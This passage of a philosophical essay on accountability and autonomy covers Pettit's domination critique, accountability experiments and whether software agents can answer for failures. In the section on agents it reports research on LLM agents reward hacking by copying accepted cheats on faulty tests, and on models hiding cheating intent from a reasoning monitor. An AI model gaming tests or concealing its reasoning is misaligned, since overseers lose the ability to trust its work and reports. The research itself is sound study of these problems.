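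The two views lead to different advice for whoever designs the system. By Carter and Kramer's measure, freedom increases if penalties become rarer or milder. For Pettit, that change doesn't increase freedom as long as the manager could bring the penalties back at will.

Blackstone objected that licensing made one man "the arbitrary and infallible judge" of disputes in learning, religion and government. He preferred a fair and impartial trial after publication. But the court he described also chose the corporal punishment at its own discretion, and Madison criticised the common law of libel for leaving fines and imprisonment to the court's "indefinite discretion". A judge with unlimited discretion can dominate a writer before or after publication. The timing argument relies only on moving the judgment to a later date, so it does not answer Pettit's objection.

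### A right to ask that has limits

Defenders of compatibility can reply that an account-taker, unlike a master who may demand anything, has only a limited right to ask about particular conduct and must judge it by a standard that the account-giver knew beforehand. Grant and Keohane build part of this into their definition, saying that accountability presupposes a general recognition that the standards are legitimate and that both parties have the authority they claim. When one state uses force against another and calls this "holding it accountable", they do not count it as accountability. Lindberg also holds that accountability requires standards or measurable expectations. By these definitions, a manager who invents the standard after the event is not holding the nurses to account.

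One of Lindberg's own examples shows that an accountable person can know the standard they will be held to and still be dominated. A director tells the organisation's chief transport officer to make sure that a rival's transport needs are never met, so that the rival will fail and lose a promotion. If the rival's transport works well, the officer will have to explain why and may suffer for it. Lindberg accepts that informal relationships like this can be accountability relationships. The officer knows exactly what the director expects, but has no safe way to object and nobody else to appeal to.

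An account-taker differs from a master, then, because the account-giver can contest both the demand and the judgment. Baldoni and colleagues' principles for software organisations provide for part of this. An agent must know what powers a role carries before adopting it. It is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and before accepting one it may state what it needs to achieve it, though the organisation can refuse. Those who judge the agent should not look beyond their own area. These principles make the demand known and limited and give the agent some say before it acts, but they do not let it appeal against the judgment afterwards, which is the protection the ward manager's nurses most obviously lack.

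The standard also has to be something other than the account-taker's wishes. Grant and Keohane describe two ways of thinking about officials entrusted with power. In one, the official is like an employee, and any departure from what the employer wants is a failure. In the other, the official is a trustee who has to use judgment, and can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the powers of the office and served its purposes. They point out that judges may even have a duty to resist the people who appointed them. Mulgan describes accountability as a way of making subordinates do what their superiors want, which is close to the employee model. Pettit's objection is hardest to answer on that model, because the employee, unlike the trustee, has no defence that is independent of the employer's wishes.

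A hospital could apply all this to the nurse by publishing the rule on prescriptions, allowing the manager to ask only about suspected breaches of it, and letting a panel the manager does not control hear appeals. If the hospital also took the bonus from every nurse who broke the rule, she would have six of the eight combinations open to her, instead of the eight she would have under the kind manager with unlimited discretion. Carter and Kramer would say she had more freedom under the kind manager, while Pettit would say that only the published rule and the panel free her from domination.

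## What people and machines do when they expect to answer

Experiments can show how people change their conduct when they expect to answer for it, though they can't settle the disagreement between Steiner, Carter, Kramer and Pettit about what counts as freedom. Psychologists have run such experiments for about half a century. In a typical one, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify a decision to somebody and leave the others anonymous.

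Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that expecting to answer for a judgment can weaken people's biases, strengthen them or have no effect. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer for it. It also helps if the person they answer to is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy and how people reach their decisions, and has not revealed any views. Few people who ask for an account meet all these conditions. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

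### Preparing for a conversation

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested two of these conditions, the timing and the account-taker's views. They asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised one group anonymity and told everyone else to expect a taped conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. Some knew nothing about that person's views, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or conservative. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half did so afterwards.

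Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity, from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between the horror of certain crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3, and someone who worked out when an execution would be justified scored 5. The average scores were:

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before the opinion | Thoughts written after the opinion |
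|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected a conversation before they had marked their opinions, they thought in clearly more complex ways only if they did not know the listener's views. Those who knew shifted their opinions towards the listener's. On a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, the average opinion was 4.8 among people who answered to nobody, about 5.5 among those expecting a liberal and about 4.4 among those expecting a conservative. People who had already marked their opinions thought in simpler ways when they expected a conversation. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to people collecting reasons why they were right.

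These effects are modest. The largest gain in complexity was half a point, and a complex opinion is not necessarily a wise one. The participants were also mostly liberal, which probably made them less willing to please a conservative, and they risked only embarrassment in the conversation. But everyone who expected to answer for their opinions knew this before giving them, and could still give any opinion they liked. The experiment therefore supports the critics' point that accountability affects conduct in advance, but it doesn't show that anyone lost an option.

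When people say what the person they answer to wants to hear, they may or may not believe it. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes the effect of accountability on what analysts say they think from its effect on how they think. In the 1989 experiment, the change seems to have been partly sincere. People shifted towards the listener's view only if they had first had time to write down their thoughts, and the shift was smaller when Tetlock and colleagues controlled statistically for the content of those thoughts. Many participants had apparently tried to see the issue as the listener would, and had partly persuaded themselves.

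Professionals do something similar when they answer to people whose preferences they know. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with real staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock and colleagues also describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they faced a sceptical board. Hall (2015) lists other studies that link accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age.

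### Answering for the method or for the result

Account-takers can also choose whether to hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A hospital could ask a nurse how she decided to give a drug without a prescription, or look only at whether the patient lived. Pure outcome accountability barely fits the definition of accountability used here, because the account-taker isn't interested in an explanation.

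Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process and outcome accountability in 1996 by asking people to judge the attitudes of others. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes how such experiments worked. Participants who answered for their process expected an interview about it. Those who answered for outcomes knew that the experimenters would compare their responses with a statistical model's, and they could earn a bonus. In Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's study, process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things people called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued that outcome accountability adds an incentive but no guidance, like shouting "get a hit" at a batter.

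Patil and colleagues doubt that this advantage carries over to real organisations. In most of the laboratory studies, people who answered for their process did not know which methods the evaluator preferred, and this uncertainty had produced the most complex thinking in the 1989 study. An employer usually has an official procedure, and employees can protect themselves by following it even if it is defective. The interview may also have made participants feel that the experimenter valued their views, whereas many of those who answered for outcomes never met an interviewer. The comparison may therefore mix the effect of what people answered for with the effect of being treated with respect.

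Later results are mixed. Across three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability improved judgments on simple tasks but not on complex ones. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2023) found no effect on accuracy or strategy use.

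*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments and found no significant overall difference in performance between the two kinds of accountability. Outcome accountability was better by about half a standard deviation in the six experiments with complex tasks, and process accountability was better by almost a full standard deviation in the three with simple ones.

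This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Three experiments are very few, and results varied widely within both groups. The analysis also leaves out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because their article did not give the necessary means and standard deviations. The data also seem to contain an error. The paper reports 1,080 participants in total, but the group sizes in its table add up to 1,362. One small computer simulation also has the same group sizes, 207 and 215, as a large forecasting tournament. If the calculation used the wrong sizes, it gave one experiment with a complex task far too much weight.

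The tournament itself is better evidence. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues had 1,850 people forecast world events for ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They randomly assigned people to answer for their accuracy, their process or both equally. Those who answered for process received ratings of their reasoning from other forecasters. They also earned points for habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often.

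Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. The pooled forecasts averaged 0.28 for people who answered for accuracy, 0.33 for those who answered for process, and 0.30 for those who answered for both. But people who answered for process wrote explanations that were more useful to other forecasters.

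Forecasters who answered to nobody did worst, at 0.41. But Chang and colleagues did not assign them at random from the same pool as the others, and gave them no training or feedback on their forecasts. Although training made no measurable difference elsewhere in the tournament, the lack of feedback could explain much of the gap. The comparison between process and outcome accountability is therefore sounder than the comparison between accountability and none.

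These results bear on autonomy because outcome accountability leaves the choice of method to the agent. Chang and colleagues gave everyone in the main experiment the same advice on forecasting, but those who answered only for accuracy could ignore it without being penalized. Patil and colleagues report a similar effect in a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, where people who answered for accuracy were less likely to follow a rule the experimenters had taught them. Freedom to choose a method is valuable where nobody knows the best one, but it comes with exposure to luck. The tournament could average out luck over as many as 137 questions. A hospital cannot do this if it judges a nurse by whether one patient survived.

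Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) notes that people often recommend accountability as a remedy for discrimination, but that no earlier field experiment had tested whether it works in workplaces.

### A penalty or an observer without a hearing

Two well-known studies show how people behave when nobody demands an explanation from them.

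Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait whenever a parent came late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres about doubled over the next few weeks, with no such increase at the four centres without a fine. Twelve weeks later the six centres abolished the fine, but parents kept coming late as often as when it was in force.

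Parents may have treated the fine as the price of extra child care and stopped feeling bad about keeping the teacher waiting. This fits Chopra and Singh's warning that a penalty alone turns a norm into a choice between obeying and paying. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer another explanation, that parents had not known what a centre would do to latecomers and learned from the small fine that the centre would do very little.

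Under either explanation, the study did not test what happens when a fine replaces asking parents to explain themselves, because the centres had no formal practice of calling late parents to account. The fine was also very small compared with monthly fees of about 1,400 shekels, and a large one might well have brought parents in on time. The study does show that adding a penalty can weaken a norm, and that removing the penalty does not necessarily restore it. A centre could fine late parents and still have the teacher ask them why they were late, but the Haifa centres did not try this.

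In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied people who had learned that they might be watched, though they faced no fine or questioning. In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views fell immediately, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Reading the articles was legal, so the readers who stayed away gave up something they had a right to do.

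Page counts do not show who stopped reading or why, and with a single event it is hard to rule out that interest in terrorism was fading for other reasons. The readers were also not accountable in the strict sense, because there was no agreed norm for what they might have to justify. They were more like nurses whose manager may ask about anything. In the 1989 experiment, a listener whose views were unknown made people think harder, but that listener was another participant with no power over them. If such a listener is a state agency, avoiding the subject may seem safer than thinking about it.

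### Agents that see a cheat accepted

Cranefield and Oren argue that a rational software agent will put more resources into the goals it answers for, to avoid sanctions. They cite March and Olsen's finding that people who may have to answer for their actions become warier of change and take fewer risks, but they think rational agents designed to reason about accountability should not have this problem. However, many current agents run on language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up human habits.

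Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how such agents react to a judgment on somebody else's conduct. "Reward hacking" means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and failed every correct program. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain why if they could not do the task as specified. An agent could submit honest code that failed, stop and explain, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

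When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The instructions still forbade cheating, so the system's apparent approval evidently influenced the agents more than the instructions did.

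Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalized. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied conduct they knew had been penalized.

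Vaid offers two explanations, and the evidence supports both. Agents may take the acceptance of cheats as permission to cheat. When agents working alone read one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so. In a comparison group that worked in teams, with an empty record and without that sentence, 4 out of 68 cheated. Agents may also learn how to cheat from the record, since even a rejected cheat shows a working way to pass the test.

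Cranefield and Oren quote Bovens, who argues that when officials answer in public, their peers also learn "what is expected of them, what works and what does not". In Vaid's experiments, however, other agents learned from a rejected cheat both that the system did not permit it and how to do it.

Agents responded much better to a warning that came before a cheat had been marked as accepted or rejected. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, while 82% cheated if the record showed the cheat as accepted. In a further experiment with an unmarked cheat, 61 out of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

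Vaid ran most of the experiments on a single OpenAI model, used only programming problems and usually planted the first cheat. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so which model cheats more may depend on the task. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

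None of these agents was told it would have to justify cheating, so the experiments show how agents respond to verdicts on other agents, not to the prospect of being judged themselves. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same faulty problems and tell only one group that a reviewer would question it about its code. Work on training suggests one way such questioning could go wrong. Vaid describes 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid the intention.

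### Known rules and unknown opinions

In all these studies, people and agents kept the options they had before, so premise 3 of the case for compatibility still holds. But expecting to answer often changed which option they took, sometimes for the worse. Whoever designs the hearing has a good deal of influence over whether the change is for the better.

Knowing the standard in advance protects an account-giver from a domineering account-taker. This is compatible with the 1989 experiment, in which people thought hardest when they did not know what the listener believed, because a person can know the standard without knowing the listener's opinion about a particular case. For example, a hospital with a published rule on prescriptions can announce that a panel will ask any nurse who breaks it how she weighed the rule against the patient's condition. If the panel doesn't hint at which decision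 it would prefer, the nurse knows what she will have to answer for but not which answer would please the panel.

She also needs to know about the panel before the emergency, so that she can think of its objections while she still has a choice. Once she has given the drug she is committed, and she will probably look for reasons why she was right, like the participants who had already marked their opinions. A hospital that wants to learn from the case should therefore have her note her reasons at the time, however briefly, and not rely only on what she says weeks later.

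The panel should ask mainly about her process, because one patient's death may be bad luck. But it should not treat the official procedure as the only good process, or nurses will learn that they are safer following the rule and letting a patient die.

For software agents, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure an honest agent's warning reaches the team before the system accepts anything. Designers could also delete rejected cheats from the shared record so that other agents cannot copy them, but Vaid did not test whether this would stop cheating from spreading. Deleting them would also remove evidence that someone holding the agents to account might need later.

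## The case that only a free agent can be called to account

Several philosophers of responsibility say that there can be no accountability without freedom, whereas critics of compatibility say that accountability takes some freedom away. If a thief tampers with a cash machine and it pays out a thousand pounds, the bank sends an engineer to find the fault. If a cashier gives the thief the same sum, the bank asks the cashier to justify it. On this view, the bank asks the cashier for a justification, and not the machine, because the cashier is free.

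If only free agents can be accountable, then accountability is compatible with some freedom. But it may still reduce the freedom it depends on, just as income tax reduces the incomes it depends on. An accountable agent may therefore have less freedom than it had before anyone could question it.

### From resentment to fitness

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), which starts from the feelings people have towards those who help or hurt them. People resent an injury done out of contempt far more than the same injury done by accident. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, Strawson took such feelings to be responses to others' goodwill or ill will. They carry a demand that others treat us with proper regard.

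A driver who hits a cyclist has an excuse if the car skidded on ice nobody could have seen. The driver did not disregard the cyclist, and everyone can still demand care from the driver in future. A four-year-old who causes the collision by releasing the handbrake is exempt, because nobody can reasonably demand that kind of care from someone so young. Strawson thought people take an "objective attitude" towards those who are exempt, and try to manage, cure or train them instead of resenting them.

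Strawson hoped to avoid the old dispute over whether anyone is free if earlier events fix everything that people do. Even if earlier events do fix everything, he argued, it would not follow that everybody acts by accident or lacks a moral sense, so people would not have to stop resenting and thanking one another. According to course notes from the Open University, the dispute may return anyway, because if resentment is appropriate only towards beings capable of free choice, somebody still has to say what that capability is.

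Gary Watson divided responsibility into attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses what that person values. Accountability also involves other people, who demand certain conduct and respond adversely when they do not get it. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (2011) describes this as the difference between being responsible and holding someone responsible. If a man who grew up surrounded by violence commits a cruel act that fully expresses his values, the act is attributable to him. But Watson thought it might be unfair to blame him as harshly as someone who had a real chance to learn better.

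*Holding others responsible* (2009) quotes Watson's remark that a person is responsible "to others for something", which matches the relation between an account-giver, an account-taker and a norm. But Watson's idea of accountability is more demanding because it includes sanctions. Levy writes in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that Watson considers a person accountable for an act if others can fairly apply sanctions to them for it. It is plainly unfair to penalise people who had no chance to comply, though it is usually not unfair to ask them what happened.

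Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), asked what gives anyone the authority to make demands. Suppose a stranger is standing on your foot. You could tell him that it hurts, and hope he dislikes causing pain. You could also tell him to move because he has no right to stand there. The second reason depends on your authority to demand that he move. When you give it, you treat him as able to recognise that authority and act on it. Darwall concluded that making a demand of someone presupposes that they are free.

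An older theory makes responsibility much easier to have. In 1930 Moritz Schlick argued that asking who is responsible is only a way of asking whom to punish or reward to influence future conduct. By this test a dog in training is responsible, and so is a program that developers adjust by rewarding good results. R. Jay Wallace objected that blame is a response to the person who did wrong, whereas Schlick's theory applies to anybody whose future conduct punishment might influence. Schlick's theory could even justify punishing someone known to be innocent. Darwall uses "Strawson's Point" for the principle that good consequences are the wrong kind of reason for holding a person responsible.

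In *A Theory of Freedom* (2001), Philip Pettit defined being free as being fit to be held responsible. People are fit if they have what he calls discursive control, which means that they can reason with others about what to do and that their relations with those others allow reasons to make a difference. A fair hearing relies on this ability, because the person giving an account can change the outcome with a good argument.

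Pettit's definition concerns fitness, though, and a nurse can be fit to answer for her conduct even if nobody ever questions her. The definition therefore doesn't show that she would remain as free in an actual hearing. A hearing before a manager who can dominate her may well make her less free.

### Why a robbery excuses the teller

Baldoni and colleagues rely on the link between freedom and accountability when they excuse a bank teller who hands over money during a robbery. The teller directly causes the loss but lacks control over the situation, which they call "avoidance potential", a term they take from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees.

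Whether the teller lacked control depends on how we describe the situation. In a similar case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), a man called Keyne gives a mugger his wallet. Keyne controlled his arm, so in one sense he could have kept the wallet. But if we take it as given that he is rational and values his life more than his money, he had no other option. Both descriptions are reasonable. Threats also range from mild to overwhelming, with no obvious point at which they remove a person's alternatives.

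Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that coercion excuses people only when it explains what they did. His example can be adapted to a bank robbery. Suppose a teller has agreed to hand over the money to a robber for a share of it. On the day, the robber decides not to rely on the agreement and points a loaded gun at her. The gun would have been enough to make her hand over the money, but she barely notices it and acts because of the agreement. She faces the same threat as an honest teller would, but it does not excuse her, because it is not why she hands over the money.

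The bank will ask even an honest teller what the robber said, whether the teller could reach the alarm and why the drawer held so much cash. The robbery fully answers the main question, but the bank learns this by asking. In Strawson's terms, the teller has an excuse and not an exemption. Baldoni and colleagues are right that the teller is not to blame, but that does not mean the teller owes no account.

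The example also shows that "only a free agent can be accountable" combines two claims. A person needs control over an act to deserve blame for it. Being able to give an account at all requires only the general ability to understand norms, act on them and explain what happened. The teller kept this ability throughout the robbery, while the cash machine never had it.

### A person who could not have done otherwise

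Frankfurt mainly argued against the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Chopra and Singh's violability argument similarly holds that a party is accountable for an expectation only if it can violate that expectation.

In Frankfurt's best-known case, Jones is deciding whether to do something that Black wants him to do. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide in favour, by a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, who played no part in what happened.

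Frankfurt proposed a different principle, that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This matches how people judge excuses. Suppose a man stays in bed instead of going to a meeting, and later learns that a flood had closed the only road. If he tells the organiser he missed the meeting because of the flood, he is being dishonest, even though he could not have got there.

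The invitee could at least have tried to go, and some critics say that Jones also had an alternative. He could have failed to decide *on his own*, so that Black had to step in. Defenders of Frankfurt reply that this alternative is too slight to matter, since Black would then have been controlling Jones. Other critics say that Jones keeps the general ability to decide otherwise, just as a motorist miles from any car still has the ability to drive. This saves only a much weaker version of the principle.

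Another objection concerns the sign Black uses to predict Jones's decision. If the sign guarantees the decision, something earlier has determined it, and many who accept the principle will deny that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones can still decide otherwise.

Derk Pereboom designed a case to answer this objection. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He would change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurred to him, and even then he might still cheat. A device in his brain will force him to cheat if such a reason occurs to him. No such reason does, and he cheats. It was not determined that he would fail to think of one, but he could not have decided to be honest without first setting off the device.

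Philosophers disagree about these cases. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* calls Frankfurt's strategy bad, although it shares his view that determinism and responsibility are compatible. Even if Frankfurt is right, the argument that accountability is compatible with autonomy still holds. Its central premise is that giving someone the standing to ask questions does not remove any options, and Frankfurt's case gives no reason to doubt that.

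Frankfurt's case challenges the inference that an agent with no alternative has nothing to answer for. A software designer could build a real version of Black. Suppose a hospital uses a software agent to buy supplies and forbids it to buy from companies owned by hospital managers. A second program blocks any purchase that would break the rule. On Monday the agent considers such a company and rejects it because of the rule. On Tuesday it tries to buy from one, and the second program stops it. The agent could not have completed a forbidden purchase on either day, but the hospital has good reason to ask about both decisions and to worry about Tuesday's.

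The hospital has regimented the purchase, so strictly speaking the agent has broken no rule about buying. It can still answer for what it chose to attempt and why, which a count of its options leaves out.

### Whether software can answer

Cranefield and Oren continue their earthquake story with a case that tests whether software can answer for a failure. The day after the supplies arrive late, the temperature falls sharply, and a mapping drone loses power and crashes. The operator's supervisor questions the operator and the drone, and learns that the drone's battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a country with a warm climate. A few days later several more drones fail, this time because the operator had postponed their maintenance without consulting a technician.

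Chopra and Singh would say that neither failure makes a drone accountable. They follow Abe Mamdani and Jeremy Pitt, who used autonomy and accountability to distinguish people and organisations from the programs that act for them. Chopra and Singh borrow from law in requiring an account-giver to be an autonomous party in its own right and an account-taker to have standing to complain. The relief organisation that flew the drone meets the first requirement, but the drone does not. They apply the same rule even to a minor requirement, such as that passwords have at least eight characters. A program can check the length, but a person or organisation must answer for any password that is too short.

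Baldoni and colleagues say that a tool cannot be accountable, but an agent that acts "autonomously, interactively and adaptively" can. They claim that software can have control, which they describe as the capability to bring about events, but not that it has free will. They also mention a definition of control as the ability to keep a given state of affairs true. A thermostat does that for the temperature of a room, so control in this sense is not enough, and accountability must depend mostly on the other conditions. The drone may fail the test for a different reason. It could not allow for the cold, so it arguably lacked control over the crash.

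Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), held that artificial agents can be accountable without being morally responsible. They compared such agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives while thinking they are playing a game. They call an agent accountable if it is a source of good or harm, and responsible only if it also has suitable intentions. By "accountable" they mean something close to what others call traceable. The drone might be the source of the crash, but that alone does not mean it owes anyone an explanation.

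Cranefield and Oren treat the question as one of ability. To take part in accountability, an agent has to plan knowing that someone may question it, decide what to record and choose how much detail the questioner needs. It should also be able to answer "why" and "what if" questions. They want agents to demand accounts as well, which means deciding when an inquiry is worthwhile, judging the answers and choosing remedies. They describe this as a research programme and do not argue that such an agent would deserve blame.

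Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, accept half of this programme. They think a machine can be an account-giver if it makes decisions without human intervention, while a simple automatic system only needs debugging. But they insist that the account-taker must have legal standing, because somebody has to be liable for the final judgment. If a drone wrongly cleared another drone after a fatal crash, the victims' families would have nobody to sue.

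These positions conflict less than they seem to, because accountability involves several tasks that can be shared. A drone can supply records and explain its decisions. The relief organisation can also apologise, pay for the damage and accept a ruling against it. Chopra and Singh are right about who must finally answer, but the organisation will answer better if its drones can explain themselves, as Cranefield and Oren argue.

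Software might one day meet the philosophers' conditions too. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who accept Frankfurt's conclusion, hold that responsible agents need "guidance control". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that whatever produces the agent's conduct must respond to reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern. A program that always gives the same output for the same input could meet this part of the requirement, as long as it acts differently when it has a good reason to.

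In Vaid's experiments, software agents cheated far less often after a warning, which looks like an understandable response to reasons. But agents also took a teammate's accepted cheat as a reason to cheat, even though their instructions still forbade it. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process behind an agent's conduct be its own, which depends partly on the agent's history. If a company trained an agent to respond in certain ways, one might suspect that the process belongs to the company.

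### When nobody could foresee the act

Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. A manufacturer normally answers for a machine because the manufacturer can predict and control how it behaves. If the machine keeps learning after it is sold, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

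Matthias's argument concerns blame, but a duty to explain does not depend on having foreseen the harm. In Chopra and Singh's example, customers can question a network provider about an outsider's attack. Patients can likewise demand an explanation from a hospital whose program learned to do something dangerous, and if the hospital has a good excuse, it has to present it.

A hospital that uses an unpredictable program will often be to blame for its earlier decision to install it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who becomes violent when drunk and punches someone. By then he cannot help himself, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Many defenders of the principle of alternative possibilities accept this kind of reasoning, which they call tracing. The hospital similarly had alternatives when it installed the program. The comparison works best if the hospital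 knew, or should have known, that the program was risky.

Cranefield and Oren suggest judging such decisions by best practice. A city council might build its storm drains to handle a once-in-20-years flood. If a once-in-100-years flood then damages the city, the council can defend itself by showing that other cities build to the same standard. A hospital could defend its choice of program in the same way, if other hospitals' practice was itself reasonable.

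Some of the gap remains when every decision was reasonable and the program still hurt someone. The victim then has an explanation but nobody to blame. The law can make the operator pay anyway, as it sometimes does for dangerous activities. It is harder to make the operator explain why the program acted as it did if nobody understands what the program learned.

### What a penalty means to a program

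Rational agents may work harder to avoid sanctions, as Cranefield and Oren expect, but how much weight a program gives a sanction depends on its designer. A firm that wanted its trading agents to ignore penalties could set that weight to zero. Someone outside the firm who holds such agents to account cannot rely on penalties without also controlling how the agents value them.

Floridi and Sanders listed measures that need no such valuation: monitoring and modifying the agent, disconnecting it from the network, and deleting it without a backup. All can protect people from a dangerous program, and monitoring and modifying it may also improve it. They are also close to what Strawson described as managing, curing or training someone who is exempt. Schlick would have been satisfied with them, because they change future conduct. Darwall could reply that people who take these measures are not addressing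 a demand to the program or asking it to accept that it did wrong.

In practice, penalties fall on organisations. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's developers had disabled the car's collision-avoidance function because it interfered with the computer's control, and the safety driver did not notice the pedestrian. Kacianka and colleagues treat the car as the account-giver and its video and logs as the account. But the immediate sanction they identify, Uber stopping its whole fleet of self-driving cars, cost the company money and did not penalise the car. They also say it was unclear whether the account-taker was Uber, the safety driver or a regulator.

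A program could pay damages only if it had money of its own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Kacianka and colleagues note that this idea brings problems of its own. For example, a company could assign its riskiest work to a robot with hardly any assets, which would be unable to pay the people it harmed.

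More recently, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, whether or not they are legal persons, and that designers should build agents to refuse illegal orders. Software could then breach duties of its own, but having duties would not by itself give it anything to lose, so an injured person would still need a claim against a person or a company.

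### Questioning the agent that acted

When an employee has to explain last month's decision, the employer can usually assume that the person explaining it is the same one who made it. This is less certain with software. In the earthquake story, the operator responds to the first drone's crash by sending every drone a new method for calculating battery life at different temperatures. If the supervisor questions one of them the next day about an earlier flight, it will be reasoning with a method it did not have during that flight.

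The drone can still report what it recorded. Cranefield and Oren call this record the trace and want it to include the state of the world at each decision, the options the agent considered, its reasons for choosing and the results. They distinguish the trace from the agent's general method of making decisions, which an update may replace. The trace may be enough to show why the drone took off. But the supervisor needs the old program, or an exact copy, to find out whether the old drone would have stayed on the ground with a fuller warning.

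An exact copy of the old program, given the same information, can provide better evidence than an updated original. Correcting every copy of a faulty program is also sensible, because each has the same fault, whereas punishing one employee for a colleague's mistake is unfair. But the operator corrected every drone, although probably only those from warm countries needed it. Cranefield and Oren warn that such remedies can burden agents that have done nothing wrong.

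Copies also make it harder to know whom to question. If a hospital runs a hundred copies of a purchasing agent and one breaks a rule, their shared name does not identify which one did. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared technical systems and rules, partly to attribute actions to particular agents, their users or other parties. To question the right agent, the hospital would also need to know which version was running and what information it had.

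An organisation avoids much of this trouble, since a hospital remains the same legal party when its staff and software change. This is a practical reason to make the hospital answer for decisions, whatever its programs turn out to be capable of. But if the hospital deletes the version of a program that made a decision, it may be unable to explain that decision properly.

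## The case that some acts must be prevented and not only answered for
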